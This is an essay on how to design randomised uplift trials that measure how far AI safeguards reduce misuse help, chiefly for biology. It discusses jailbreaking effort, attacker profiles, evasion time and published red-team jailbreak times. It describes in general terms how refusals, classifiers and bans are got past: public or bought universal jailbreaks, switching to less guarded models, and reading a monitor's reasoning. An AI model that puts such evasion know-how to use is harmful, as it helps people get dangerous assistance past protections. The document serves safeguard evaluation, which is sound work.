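# How much jailbreaking skill, time and help to give participants in AI uplift trials

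## What a trial of a safeguarded model measures

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The task has some bearing on misuse, most often in biology, and the participants usually have little training in the field. Uplift is the gain in task success with the model compared with using the internet alone. Developers and governments are interested in these trials because a model's score on a written test is a poor guide to what a person could do with its help. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of this work. The 16 studies they discussed had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and seven of them looked at misuse by an attacker.

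The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, researchers at the policy institute RAND apply it to any improvement AI makes to human performance, while the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means changes between model versions.

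Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A participant in a misuse trial who meets a refusal may give up, or may try a jailbreak, which is any way of getting a safeguarded model to give help that its developer wants it to withhold. Unlike in most trials of, say, programming assistants, the result therefore depends on both how much the model can help and how far participants get past its refusals. Separating these two effects requires three groups of participants.

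### The three arms

An arm is a group of participants who work under the same conditions. Organisers assign people to arms at random, so that apart from those conditions the groups differ only by chance.

Participants in the internet-only arm work without AI models, which is harder to arrange now that search engines mix AI-written text into their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, mentions trials that limit this arm to the kind of material that was online in 2023, and warns that designers have a lot of latitude in choosing the restrictions.

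Participants in the safeguarded arm have the internet plus the model with its refusals and filters switched on, roughly as a customer would use it. Those in the unrestricted arm have the internet plus a version of the same model that does not refuse or filter. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, for example, describes *Claude Fable 5* as one of two configurations of a single model. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted. A pair like this would suit a trial, provided the second version answers everything the task calls for.

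Both versions also have to stay fixed while the trial runs, because an update that changes how often the model refuses also changes the treatment in the safeguarded arm. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed began to see many more refusals from nominally the same model after an update that nobody on the project controlled.

Many three-group trials compare different groups from these. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested how an Amazon model affected 527 participants' plans (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). One group worked without the model, one with it, and one without it on the first day and with it on the second. This design separates the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends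 comparing people alone, the model alone and people with the model, which shows whether the human adds anything. Neither design varies the safeguards, so neither can measure their effect.

### Refusal training, classifiers and account bans

Safeguards include several mechanisms, which hinder participants in different ways. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set for a hypothetical developer.

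In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. The participant sees a polite refusal and can then try again.

A classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, one classifier reads each request before the assistant does, and another reads the request and the answer together. A participant may therefore persuade the assistant to answer but never see the answer, because the second classifier blocks it. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) describes an older arrangement in which the model was instructed to reply more cautiously to flagged requests, and only severe cases were blocked outright. A participant could then get a weakened answer and mistake it for the best the model could give.

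Developers can ban users who make a pattern of suspicious requests, and identity checks make it hard for those users to return under another name. Bans are hard to use in a trial because a banned participant stops producing data. Clymer and colleagues propose letting testers keep their accounts, telling them when they would have been banned, and adding to their score the hours a real user would need to regain access. Some monitoring is even slower. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks outside the live conversation. These might never affect a participant whose only session lasts an afternoon.

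A trial has to specify which safeguards were on in each arm, including the unrestricted one. Switching off the classifiers doesn't remove refusal training, so the model may still decline requests.

### The protective effect

Write pC for the success rate of the internet-only arm (C for control), pS for that of the safeguarded arm and pU for that of the unrestricted arm. The unrestricted model's uplift is pU − pC. The uplift that survives the safeguards is pS − pC. The protective effect is the share of the unrestricted model's uplift that the safeguards remove:

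protective effect = 1 − (pS − pC) / (pU − pC)

The effect is 100% if the safeguarded arm does no better than the internet-only arm, and zero if it does as well as the unrestricted arm. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Unprepared participants | Participants prepared for jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-only success (pC) | 10% | 10% |
| Unrestricted success (pU) | 40% | 40% |
| Safeguarded success (pS) | 16% | 31% |
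| Uplift without safeguards | 30 points | 30 points |
| Uplift with safeguards | 6 points | 21 points |
| Protective effect | 80% | 30% |

The model and its safeguards are the same in both columns, and only the participants differ. A reader who saw only one column would form a very different opinion of the safeguards depending on which one it was.

The difference can come from the share of the safeguarded arm that gets past the safeguards. Suppose that this share is e, that these participants then do as well as the unrestricted arm, and that everyone else does no better than with the internet. Then pS = pC + e(pU − pC), and the protective effect is 1 − e. An effect of 80% means that one participant in five got through, and 30% means that seven in ten did.

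Real evasion is messier, because it takes time away from the task and because a jailbroken answer may be worse than a freely given one. Anthropic has some evidence on the second point from a public challenge in which red teamers, people engaged to try to defeat the safeguards, sought answers to eight dangerous questions. Graders counted the relevant details in each answer. Averaged over the eight questions, successful jailbreaks scored about 4.8, against about 7.0 for a model that did not refuse. I would not lean on the size of that gap, and

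Anthropic's own explanation is that the red teamers moved on as soon as an answer passed. On one question the jailbroken answers even scored slightly higher. If evaders do get only a fraction q of the full uplift, the protective effect becomes 1 − eq. It is 80% if half the participants get through and gain 40% of the full uplift, and also 80% if one in five get through and gain all of it.

Because the measure is a share, it doesn't show how much uplift remains. With pC at 10% and pU at 90%, an 80% effect still leaves 16 points of uplift. The measure is also unstable in small trials. With 50 people in each arm, the unprepared column corresponds to 5, 20 and 8 successes, and one more success in the safeguarded arm lowers the effect from 80% to 73%. If the unrestricted model had raised the count only from 5 to 6, one more success in the safeguarded arm could lower the effect from 100% to zero.

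Cheating in the internet-only arm flatters the safeguards, which is perhaps less obvious. If some of its members quietly use a chatbot and pC rises from 10% to 14%, the calculated effect climbs from 80% to 92%. (All these figures are illustrative too.)

### When an arm is missing

Few published trials have all three arms. Anthropic ran one for Claude 3 in 2024, using questions about harmful biology. People using the model without safeguards were slightly more accurate and faster than people with internet search. The group using the model with safeguards showed no change in accuracy or speed. Taken literally, the safeguards removed 100% of the uplift, but that uplift was minor, and Anthropic reported neither the success rates nor how hard the safeguarded group tried to get round refusals. Gupta and colleagues list what appears to be the same trial, with 30 participants and no significant uplift.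 If so, each arm had about ten people, and a finding of no change in a group that small is weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

Without an unrestricted arm, a low pS may mean strong safeguards or a weak model. Suppose pC is 10% and pS is 12%. If the unrestricted model would have brought participants to 40%, the safeguards removed 93% of its uplift. If it would have brought them to 13%, the safeguards removed a third of an uplift of only 3 percentage points.

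A high pS is more informative, though still incomplete. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices given several 2025 models with safeguards in place were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. Of the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information despite the safeguards. This is good evidence that the safeguards did not stop most people on those tasks. The trial cannot show what share of the uplift the safeguards removed, because nobody worked with an unrestricted model.

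Trials often leave out the safeguarded arm when a developer wants to know the worst a model could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon. They had either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus Claude with its safeguards removed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which also ran without safety classifiers. Trials like these can support a claim about capability, but they don't measure whether refusals would have held.

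In the tests Gupta and colleagues report, their model first crossed the threshold for radiological weapons. The developer then added training against the relevant requests and updated its content filter, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when retested. Testing before and after such changes can substitute for a two-arm trial, but knowing only whether the model crossed a threshold doesn't show the size of the protective effect.

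### Getting good answers and getting any answer

Elicitation is getting the best help a model can give, whether or not it refuses. It takes clear questions, follow-ups, and enough judgement to notice a wrong answer. Evasion is getting a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. People often treat both as one skill, "skill with AI", but researchers who do this in a trial will misinterpret the results.

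Zhang and colleagues found a large gap in elicitation: models working alone often beat the novices using them. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues similarly thought that complete beginners would show little uplift now but might show a good deal after six months of learning the tools. Both observations concern skill at getting good answers from a willing model, which is separate from skill at getting past refusals. Someone with the first skill may still give up at the first refusal, and a practised jailbreaker may not know whether the chemistry in an answer is right. In Anthropic's challenge, red teamers needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader on one question, and an attacker at home would not have that feedback.

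Skill in elicitation and skill in evasion also affect the formula differently. Suppose better elicitation raises pU from 40% to 60%. If one in five participants still gets past the safeguards, pS rises from 16% to 20%. The protective effect stays at 80%, but the remaining uplift grows from 6 to 10 percentage points. Training in evasion raises only pS, so the protective effect falls. A designer who offers "AI training" therefore needs to say which kind, and to give any elicitation training to both arms that use the model.

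Scoring can also conflate refusal with inability. On one of their benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues gave models working alone a zero for each refusal. This fairly measures what the models provide when asked plainly, but it scores a model that refuses a question the same as one that can't answer it.

### Why participants cannot simply cooperate

A drug trial relies on patients to roughly follow the doctor's instructions. Some miss doses, which statisticians can account for, but no patient tries to stop the drug from working, and its effect on the body does not depend on how clever the patient is. The usual advice for AI trials rests on the same assumption. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists uneven compliance with instructions about AI use as a threat to a trial's validity and recommends monitoring it.

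That advice is sound for the internet-only arm. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees observed that anyone with a browser can find a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial's control group probably cannot get the experimental drug.

Compliant participants are a problem in the safeguarded arm, because the safeguards are part of the treatment and real attackers would try to defeat them. If the arm is full of people who accept a refusal and go back to the search engine, almost any safeguard will look strong. The way participants are paid can also make them less likely to challenge refusals. Zhang and colleagues argue that most of their written-task participants had little reason to cheat, since they earned an hourly wage with no bonus for performance. People paid this way also have little reason to argue with a refusal.

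pS therefore depends on both the safeguards and the participants' effort, and a protective effect reported without that effort is incomplete. Even the length of the session can change the effect. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for a curve for each red teamer that plots the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the hours spent on evasion.

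## Deciding which attacker the participants stand for

A trial's designer can't decide how much effort is enough without first naming the attacker whose effort the participants should reproduce. An afternoon is plenty of time to represent someone who gives up at the first refusal, but far too little for someone who would keep trying for months.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guide *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) recommends that developers write threat profiles before they train a model. A threat profile names the actor, the harmful task, how the actor could use the model for that task and how harm would follow. For a trial of a safeguarded model, the profile also has to cover how the actor responds when the model refuses.

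### Four attackers

A casual user asks a question, meets a refusal and stops. Participants need no preparation to act this way, so they usually will if the designer doesn't choose which attacker they represent. But a casual user is a poor model of serious misuse. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a person spends more than two weeks on it, and someone that committed probably won't stop at one refusal.

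A determined amateur searches the web for published jailbreaks and tries them in turn. The amateur's chances depend on which jailbreaks are available that week and whether the developer has already responded to them. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to counter newly discovered jailbreaks. A trial that keeps its model fixed therefore makes public jailbreaks look somewhat more useful than they would be in practice. Participants in this role also need clear permission to jailbreak. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests waiving the terms of service for red teams, and the same reasoning applies to trials, because a participant who thinks jailbreaking is against the rules will behave like a casual user.

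Another kind of amateur buys a working jailbreak or borrows one from a friend, which takes money or contacts but no skill. Clymer and colleagues' typical novice has up to $30,000, and their developer buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. If the jailbreak is universal, meaning it works on nearly every dangerous request, the buyer gets almost the same help as participants in the unrestricted arm. Giving participants such a jailbreak mostly tests whether it still works. A trial can't show whether one is for sale or how long it would keep working.

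A skilled jailbreaker finds new ways past the safeguards and can adapt when one of them stops working.

The figures below are illustrative. As in the earlier example, the success rate is 10% in the internet-only arm and 40% in the unrestricted arm, and everyone who gets past the safeguards gets the full uplift.

| Attacker | What participants would need | Share who get through | Safeguarded success (pS) | Protective effect |
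|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Nothing | 10% | 13% | 90% |
| Amateur who searches | Permission and time | 40% | 22% | 60% |
| Amateur who buys or borrows | A working jailbreak | 90% | 37% | 10% |
| Skilled jailbreaker | Existing skill and time | 80% | 34% | 20% |

The buyer does better here than the skilled jailbreaker, which is quite possible because the buyer starts with a working jailbreak. Describing attackers as more or less "sophisticated" hides this.

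A trial that recruits from the general public will mix these types, so its overall result can be misleading. Suppose that of 100 would-be attackers, 70 are casual users, 20 search for jailbreaks, 8 buy one and 2 are skilled. With the shares in the table, about 24 of them get through, so the protective effect is 76%. Without the casual users, who are the least likely to carry out an attack, it falls to 44%.

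### Biology novices who can jailbreak

A novice in biology may still be skilled at jailbreaking. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as having little or no experience in the risk domain but don't mention experience with AI, so a programmer who collects jailbreaks as a hobby could count as one.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft describes an attacker along several dimensions. One is scientific expertise and laboratory experience, and another is the ability to get access to models and use them well, including getting round safeguards. An attacker can therefore have little laboratory experience but be good at using models. The draft lists time and access to materials separately.

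Recruitment can even push biological knowledge and jailbreaking skill in opposite directions. An organiser who turns away biology students at a university may end up with more computing students. The remedy is to measure jailbreaking skill at the start, in the same way as biological knowledge. For uplift trials generally, the institute prefers a short preliminary test to asking people how skilled they are. That seems wise here too, since people may exaggerate their jailbreaking experience or be unwilling to admit it.

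Groups are harder to represent than lone attackers because a group needs only one member who can jailbreak. One of the draft's example attackers is an organised violent group with several members and some funding. If, for illustration, each member independently had a one in five chance of jailbreaking the model, a group of four would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Participants who work alone and are not allowed to share what they find can therefore represent only a lone attacker.

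### Matching a realistic attacker

After naming an attacker, the designer must decide whether to give participants the same skill and resources as that attacker, give them more, or leave jailbreaking out of the trial.

The argument for matching participants to the likely attackers is that a developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know what would probably happen. Participants with unusual skill and help might defeat safeguards that would stop nearly every amateur, and the developer might then withhold a useful model or tighten its filters until they block working biologists. If the participants resemble the likely attackers, the developer can use the measured effect more or less directly in a risk estimate.

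Matching participants to an attacker can call for strong participants. In its comments to NIST, the American standards agency, the policy institute IAPS (2024) asked for guidance on "adversary simulation", by which it meant realistically simulating persistent, well-resourced and highly motivated attackers.

Nobody knows the attackers well enough to match participants to them, because there have been few chemical and biological attacks to learn from. An attacker's motivation is probably the hardest thing to copy. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that organisations may also be unable to reproduce an attacker's time, resources or niche expertise, and that a realistic imitation could be dangerous or unethical.

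Most of these errors make the safeguards look better than they are, because participants tend to have less time and less at stake than the serious attackers they are meant to match. Designers can allow for this when they interpret the result. The institute's draft suggests a "margin of safety" between measured and actual risk, partly because attackers may have more time, resources and knowledge than the testers had. But designers need the same missing knowledge about attackers to choose the size of the margin.

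The term "realistic attacker" also covers a range of people. Clymer and colleagues treat the time novices would devote to an attempt as a distribution, with some giving up early and others persisting for a long time. A trial matched to the middle of that distribution provides little evidence about the most persistent attackers, who may account for much of the danger.

### Giving participants more than an attacker would have

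Aiming for an upper bound on what attackers could do is attractive because nobody needs to know exactly who the attackers are. If participants with every advantage still fail, weaker attackers should fail too.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind gives a related reason for strengthening its red teams, which is that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's own staff. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) therefore call it naive to conclude that outsiders can't use a protected model to cause real harm just because the staff can't use it to cause simulated harm. To compensate, Google DeepMind's approach gives the red team extra advantages. Its members might know exactly how the safeguards work, or the developer might loosen the safeguards' thresholds so that the system is easier to attack.

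*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies similar caution to capabilities. It recommends that evaluators test dangerous capabilities at the upper limit of what the model can do. In an uplift trial, that advice applies mainly to the unrestricted arm.

Making up for participants' missing effort is a more modest aim than making them more capable than any likely attacker. A participant with three hours and a full description of the filters may still be less likely to succeed than someone with six months and no description. Many people can also attack a public model at once and share what they find, and Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to become less effective as the pool of adversaries grows. A designer who wants to call a result an upper bound has to show that participants had more of everything that matters, including time, than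 any likely attacker would.

Even then, the extra support could lower participants' success rate, pS. If they spend half of a short trial learning to jailbreak, more of them may get past the safeguards but fewer may finish the biology. The time for any extra support therefore has to be added to the time for the task.

This approach is weakest when the participants succeed. Suppose that, with every advantage, they reduce the protective effect to 20%. The effect against a determined amateur could then be anything from 20% upwards, which is of little use to a developer deciding whether to release the model. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They write that red teaming lets them measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

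Some advantages suit red teams but not trial participants. Loosened safeguard thresholds, for example, help a red team find weaknesses, but in a trial they would change the treatment, because the safeguarded arm would use a less protected system than customers get. Giving participants better information or more time would not change the system.

### Keeping jailbreaking out of the trial

To measure uplift, researchers need many novices, and the result for a given model stays useful for a while. Measuring evasion takes fewer people with more skill and more hours, and researchers have to repeat the work as new jailbreaks appear. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends regular reassessment for this reason, but hardly anyone could afford to rerun a large trial that often.

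A designer can therefore run the trial with only an internet-only arm and an unrestricted arm, and have red teamers test the safeguards separately. Clymer and colleagues propose this kind of separation. Their red teamers should be more competent on average than individual novices, with strong incentives and at least comparable resources, so that the test errs towards underrating the safeguards. In clear cases, experts can compare the time a user would lose to jailbreaking with the time the model's help would save. If jailbreaking takes longer than the time saved, the safeguards may deter attackers even though everyone would get through eventually. A trial that records only who got through would not detect this deterrent effect.

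The drawback is that researchers never observe a novice both jailbreak a model and then use it. Anyone combining the two results has to assume how novices would use a jailbroken model after hours of refusals. They may be tired or have lost confidence in the model. Either would reduce the harm, so a calculation that ignores these effects will understate the protection. The calculation could also overstate the protection if novices are better at jailbreaking than the red team's results suggest.

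The best choice depends on what the trial has to show. If a developer wants to show that its safeguards are good enough, it is safer to give participants too much support than too little, since weak participants would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. A critic who wants to show that the safeguards are inadequate needs participants who match the attacker, because success with far more support would show only that an unlikely attacker can get through. Separation makes most sense when the safeguards change often or when the decision involves several kinds of attacker.

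### What official guidance asks

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft is the most specific, and it treats red teams and trial participants differently. It recommends that developers compare a red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker, and consider compensating for any remaining gap, for instance by giving the team extra access to the model or splitting a complex task into parts. The team should also know at least as much about the system as an attacker could find out. For uplift trials, the draft recommends that participants' expertise match the attacker's, and that the time available also match when a trial simulates malicious use.

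The difference makes sense because extra help doesn't invalidate a weakness that a red team finds, but it does change the success rate that a trial is meant to estimate.

In its comments on the first draft of the guidance, CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group, asked the institute to go further and encourage developers to teach red teams the common ways of bypassing safeguards. The second draft's red-teaming recommendations don't include this training, but they do include realistic deployment conditions, which CDT had also requested. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST took comments on the second draft until March 2025.

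The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is also voluntary. The European Commission describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter concerns only the providers of the most advanced models. Two of the code's provisions matter here, and readers could easily confuse them.

One provision, on elicitation, is that developers should at least match the relevant misuse actors' ability to get the most out of a model, using techniques such as prompt engineering and further training. This concerns how much help an attacker could obtain, so it applies more to the unrestricted arm than to the safeguarded one. The other is that developers should test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking, at a breadth and depth that fits how far their acceptance of the risk depends on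 those safeguards. It sets no particular level of attacker skill. In practice, a company whose model would be dangerous without its refusals should run a more demanding test than one whose model could barely help an attacker.

Samwald and colleagues also want evaluation teams to have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, which an unrestricted arm requires.

Britain's AI Security Institute recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with a model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The institute sees value in naming the threat actors and any assumptions in these requirements. Doing the same would be useful in trials, because a claim that safeguards stop lone amateurs who rely on public jailbreaks is easier to design a trial around than a claim that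 they "prevent misuse", which is hard to test.

### Other models within reach

Someone whose request is refused can also try a different model, such as a competitor's product with weaker filters or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. People can train an open-weight model further to weaken its refusals, and the developer has little chance of withdrawing it. If participants in the safeguarded arm may use any model, the trial measures the effect of the least guarded model they can get that is good enough to help them.

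The effect on the result can be large. Suppose the success rate is 10% with the internet alone, 40% with the unrestricted version of the tested model and 30% with a freely available open-weight model. One participant in five gets past the tested model's safeguards, and the other four switch to the open-weight model. The success rate in the safeguarded arm is then 32%. By the usual formula, the protective effect is only 27%, although the safeguards stopped four participants out of five.

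An additional arm, whose members may use every model except the tested one, helps to explain this. They succeed 30% of the time. Compared with them, the unrestricted model adds 10 percentage points and the safeguarded model adds 2, so the safeguards remove 80% of what the tested model would have added. The 27% is also correct, but it measures how far the safeguards keep the task out of reach for someone who can use other models. The 80% measures how well they contain the tested model's own contribution, which is a much smaller amount of uplift.

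Developers will usually care more about the second comparison, and official guidance tends to favor it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends judging a model's additional risk against the tools attackers already have, including existing models. Samwald and colleagues list analyses of other models on the market among the ways to gather information about a risk. This comparison doesn't measure the total danger, though. If the open-weight model also brought participants to 40%, the tested model would add nothing and its safeguards would have nothing to remove, but the danger would be just as great. The developer could not reduce it by changing what its model refuses.

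Participants might also substitute only in part, doing most of the work with the tested model and using a second model for the parts it refuses. The safeguarded arm could then do almost as well as the unrestricted arm, even if the second model would be of little use on its own.

A designer can avoid the problem by banning other models in every arm. That gives a clean measure of one product's safeguards, but only for an attacker who wouldn't switch, and someone has to check that participants obey. Allowing other models in every arm is closer to how people behave. Allowing them only in the safeguarded arm mixes the two effects, and so does letting participants decide. In the written-task trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices had several models to choose from, and most had little difficulty with safeguards. One permissive model might have been enough for that, so the finding doesn't show that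 every model was easy to get past.

### Writing the attacker into the protocol

The description of the attacker belongs in the protocol before recruitment starts, because it determines whom to recruit and what to give them. It should cover biology and jailbreaking separately, along with time, money, outside help and other models. It should also state whether participants match the attacker or exceed them. A protocol for a trial about determined amateurs might include this sentence, in which the numbers are illustrative:

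> Participants in the safeguarded arm stand for one adult who works alone, has no biology training beyond school and has never succeeded at jailbreaking. This attacker would spend up to 40 hours and no money on getting past refusals. The attacker could find public jailbreaks but has no private ones and no expert help, and would use no AI model except the one under test. Participants will have at least as much time and information as this attacker.

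## Setting how long participants may work

The attacker in that sample protocol would spend up to 40 hours on getting past refusals. With 50 people in the safeguarded arm, a matching trial could need 2,000 hours for evasion alone, so organisers have good reason to stop much earlier. When they do, some participants will still be facing refusals. The organisers will know only that these people had not succeeded yet, which is not enough to count them as stopped by the safeguards.

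### Jailbreaking as a time-to-event problem

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a study ends while many patients are still alive, because they know only that these patients will live longer than the study lasted. Statisticians call such observations censored and analyse them by treating the outcome as the time until some event. In a trial of a safeguarded model, the event is getting past the safeguards, and the time is the participant's evasion time, meaning the hours spent on that rather than on the task.

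F(T) is the share of participants who get through within T hours. It is the share called e earlier, but now depends on the time limit. Under the same assumptions as before, the protective effect after T hours is 1 − F(T).

In the simplest model, a participant who is still blocked has the same chance of getting through in the next hour however long the attempt has already lasted. Suppose, for illustration, that half the participants get through within 7 hours. The number still blocked then halves every 7 hours, so F(T) = 1 − 2^(−T/7). With the earlier success rates of 10% for the internet-only arm and 40% for the unrestricted arm, the results are:

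| Evasion time allowed | Share who get through | Safeguarded success (pS) | Protective effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 18% | 15% | 82% |
| 8 hours | 55% | 26% | 45% |
| 40 hours | 98% | 39% | 2% |

The model, the safeguards and the participants' ability are the same in every row. Even so, a developer who ran the trial for an afternoon could report that the safeguards were strong, while a critic who ran it for a working week could report that they were nearly worthless.

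Averaging the times of only the participants who succeeded understates how long evasion takes. If the median time for a group of 50 is 7 hours, about nine would succeed in a two-hour session, taking just under an hour on average. A better estimate also includes the hours of those who failed. The 50 participants work on evasion for about 91 hours in total, and nine successes in 91 hours is a rate of roughly 0.1 per hour, which corresponds to a median of 7 hours. With so few successes, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 15 hours. It also depends entirely on the assumption that the rate is constant.

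### What a short session cannot tell apart

In another invented example, the split group, only 30% of participants can ever get past the safeguards, and half of those do it within 1.5 hours. The other 70% would fail however long they tried. The participants in the previous example, who all get through eventually, are the slow group.

| Evasion time allowed | Slow group: share through | Slow group: protective effect | Split group: share through | Split group: protective effect |
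|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 18% | 82% | 18% | 82% |
| 8 hours | 55% | 45% | 29% | 71% |
| 40 hours | 98% | 2% | 30% | 70% |

After two hours, both groups would have the same number of successes, even though the safeguards would permanently stop most of the split group and only delay the slow group. The timing of successes within those two hours hardly helps to distinguish them. Out of 100 people, the slow group would have about 9 successes in each hour, while the split group would have 11 in the first hour and 7 in the second. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. By 8 hours, the difference would show even with 50 people in the arm, because about 27 of the slow group would have succeeded, compared with about 15 of the split group.

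Real participants probably resemble a mixture of the two. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, describes a campaign in which red teamers looked for universal jailbreaks against the classifier that screens cybersecurity requests. A universal jailbreak had to get forbidden answers to all six example requests. In 1,375 hours of combined work, the red teamers made 21 submissions, including six complete universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones that worked on at least four of the six requests. OpenAI observed anecdotally that the more skilled groups succeeded in less time, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported no universal jailbreak.

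Some teams succeeded fairly quickly, while others worked longer without succeeding. That pattern could mean that some teams would never succeed, or that all of them would eventually succeed but at very different speeds. The less skilled teams' times are censored, meaning that their work ended before they succeeded, so only more hours would have shown which explanation was right.

The time per jailbreak in this campaign also depends heavily on which hours are counted. Dividing 1,375 hours by six gives about 229 hours for each complete jailbreak, though the skilled groups presumably needed far fewer. This figure is not an estimate of how long one person would take, because a team could submit more than once and OpenAI did not publish each team's hours. But quoting only the fastest team's time would be the same mistake as averaging over only the successes.

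### How long AISI's experts took

The clearest published figures on how long jailbreaking takes come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose red teamers look for universal jailbreaks and record the time each one takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack on the older model. Jailbreaking the newer model took over 7 hours of expert effort and required a new attack.

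AISI calls this a roughly 40-fold increase and attributes it to extra layers of safeguards, such as safety training and real-time monitoring, and to more work by companies on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. But the two times measure somewhat different work, since the 10 minutes were for reusing a known attack and the 7 hours for inventing one. The ratio therefore doesn't show how long an expert without a public attack would have needed on the older model.

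Jailbreaking times also vary with the subject of the request and between developers. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at AISI, described one model that took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. In the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he reported that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. He called time to attack "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

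In newer cybersecurity tests, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex in about 10 hours of manual work. With up to 200 tries per request, it succeeded on about 78% of the requests in a test set supplied by OpenAI. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that AISI had needed six hours of expert work to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a more general model. That jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious request OpenAI provided, including in longer sessions where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

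| Model | Requests | Expert time | What the time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older of AISI's two models | Biology | 10 minutes | A public attack, found and applied |
| Newer of AISI's two models | Biology | Over 7 hours | A new universal jailbreak |
| Model described by Davies | Biology | About 5 hours | A jailbreak for biological misuse |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes | A jailbreak for those requests |
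| GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | About 10 hours | A universal jailbreak that relied on retries |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak that worked on every request supplied |

The jailbreaks differed in how reliably they worked and in the kind of session they had to work in, and AISI's team had gained experience in the meantime, so the drop from 10 hours to six doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards got weaker. Davies observed that whenever defenders made progress, his team responded with more sophisticated attacks. A series of expert times therefore reflects progress by both attackers and defenders.

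Published figures for later models are less precise. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch and developed some of them within hours. For GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate can't be converted into hours without knowing how quickly an attacker can try again and how similar successive attempts are. If every attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success, but a person who repeats the same idea will probably get the same refusal.

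### Why novices' times may be very different

None of these figures, including the 7 hours in the worked example, can serve as the median for a group of novices. AISI expects a novice to take "far longer" to develop an attack like the one on its newer biology model.

The recorded hours don't account for what the experts knew beforehand, and a novice would start without that knowledge. A red teamer can apply a public attack in ten minutes if they already follow such attacks and can tell which ones are likely to work.

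AISI's experts have sometimes had help that no outsider would get. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes AISI's tests of the biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The testers saw prototypes and non-public details of the safeguards' design, and they could read the monitoring model's reasoning, which helped them find its weaknesses faster. OpenAI also switched off account bans during the work. By the end, finding a universal attack set off so many warnings that AISI thought monitoring would probably have identified a real attacker and led to a ban. AISI doesn't name the two models in its 10-minute and 7-hour comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much of this help the testers had in those tests.

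Each expert time is also a single result from one team on one model. It shows that a capable team could do the job in that time, but it doesn't give the median or spread of times for other people.

Novices in a trial have an easier goal than AISI's experts in one respect. They need answers only to the questions that arise in one task, while the experts usually look for a jailbreak that works across a whole range of requests. AISI found that safeguards cover even a single misuse category unevenly, and that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A participant can therefore finish a task without achieving what AISI would call a jailbreak, which may help explain why most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial reported little difficulty with safeguards.

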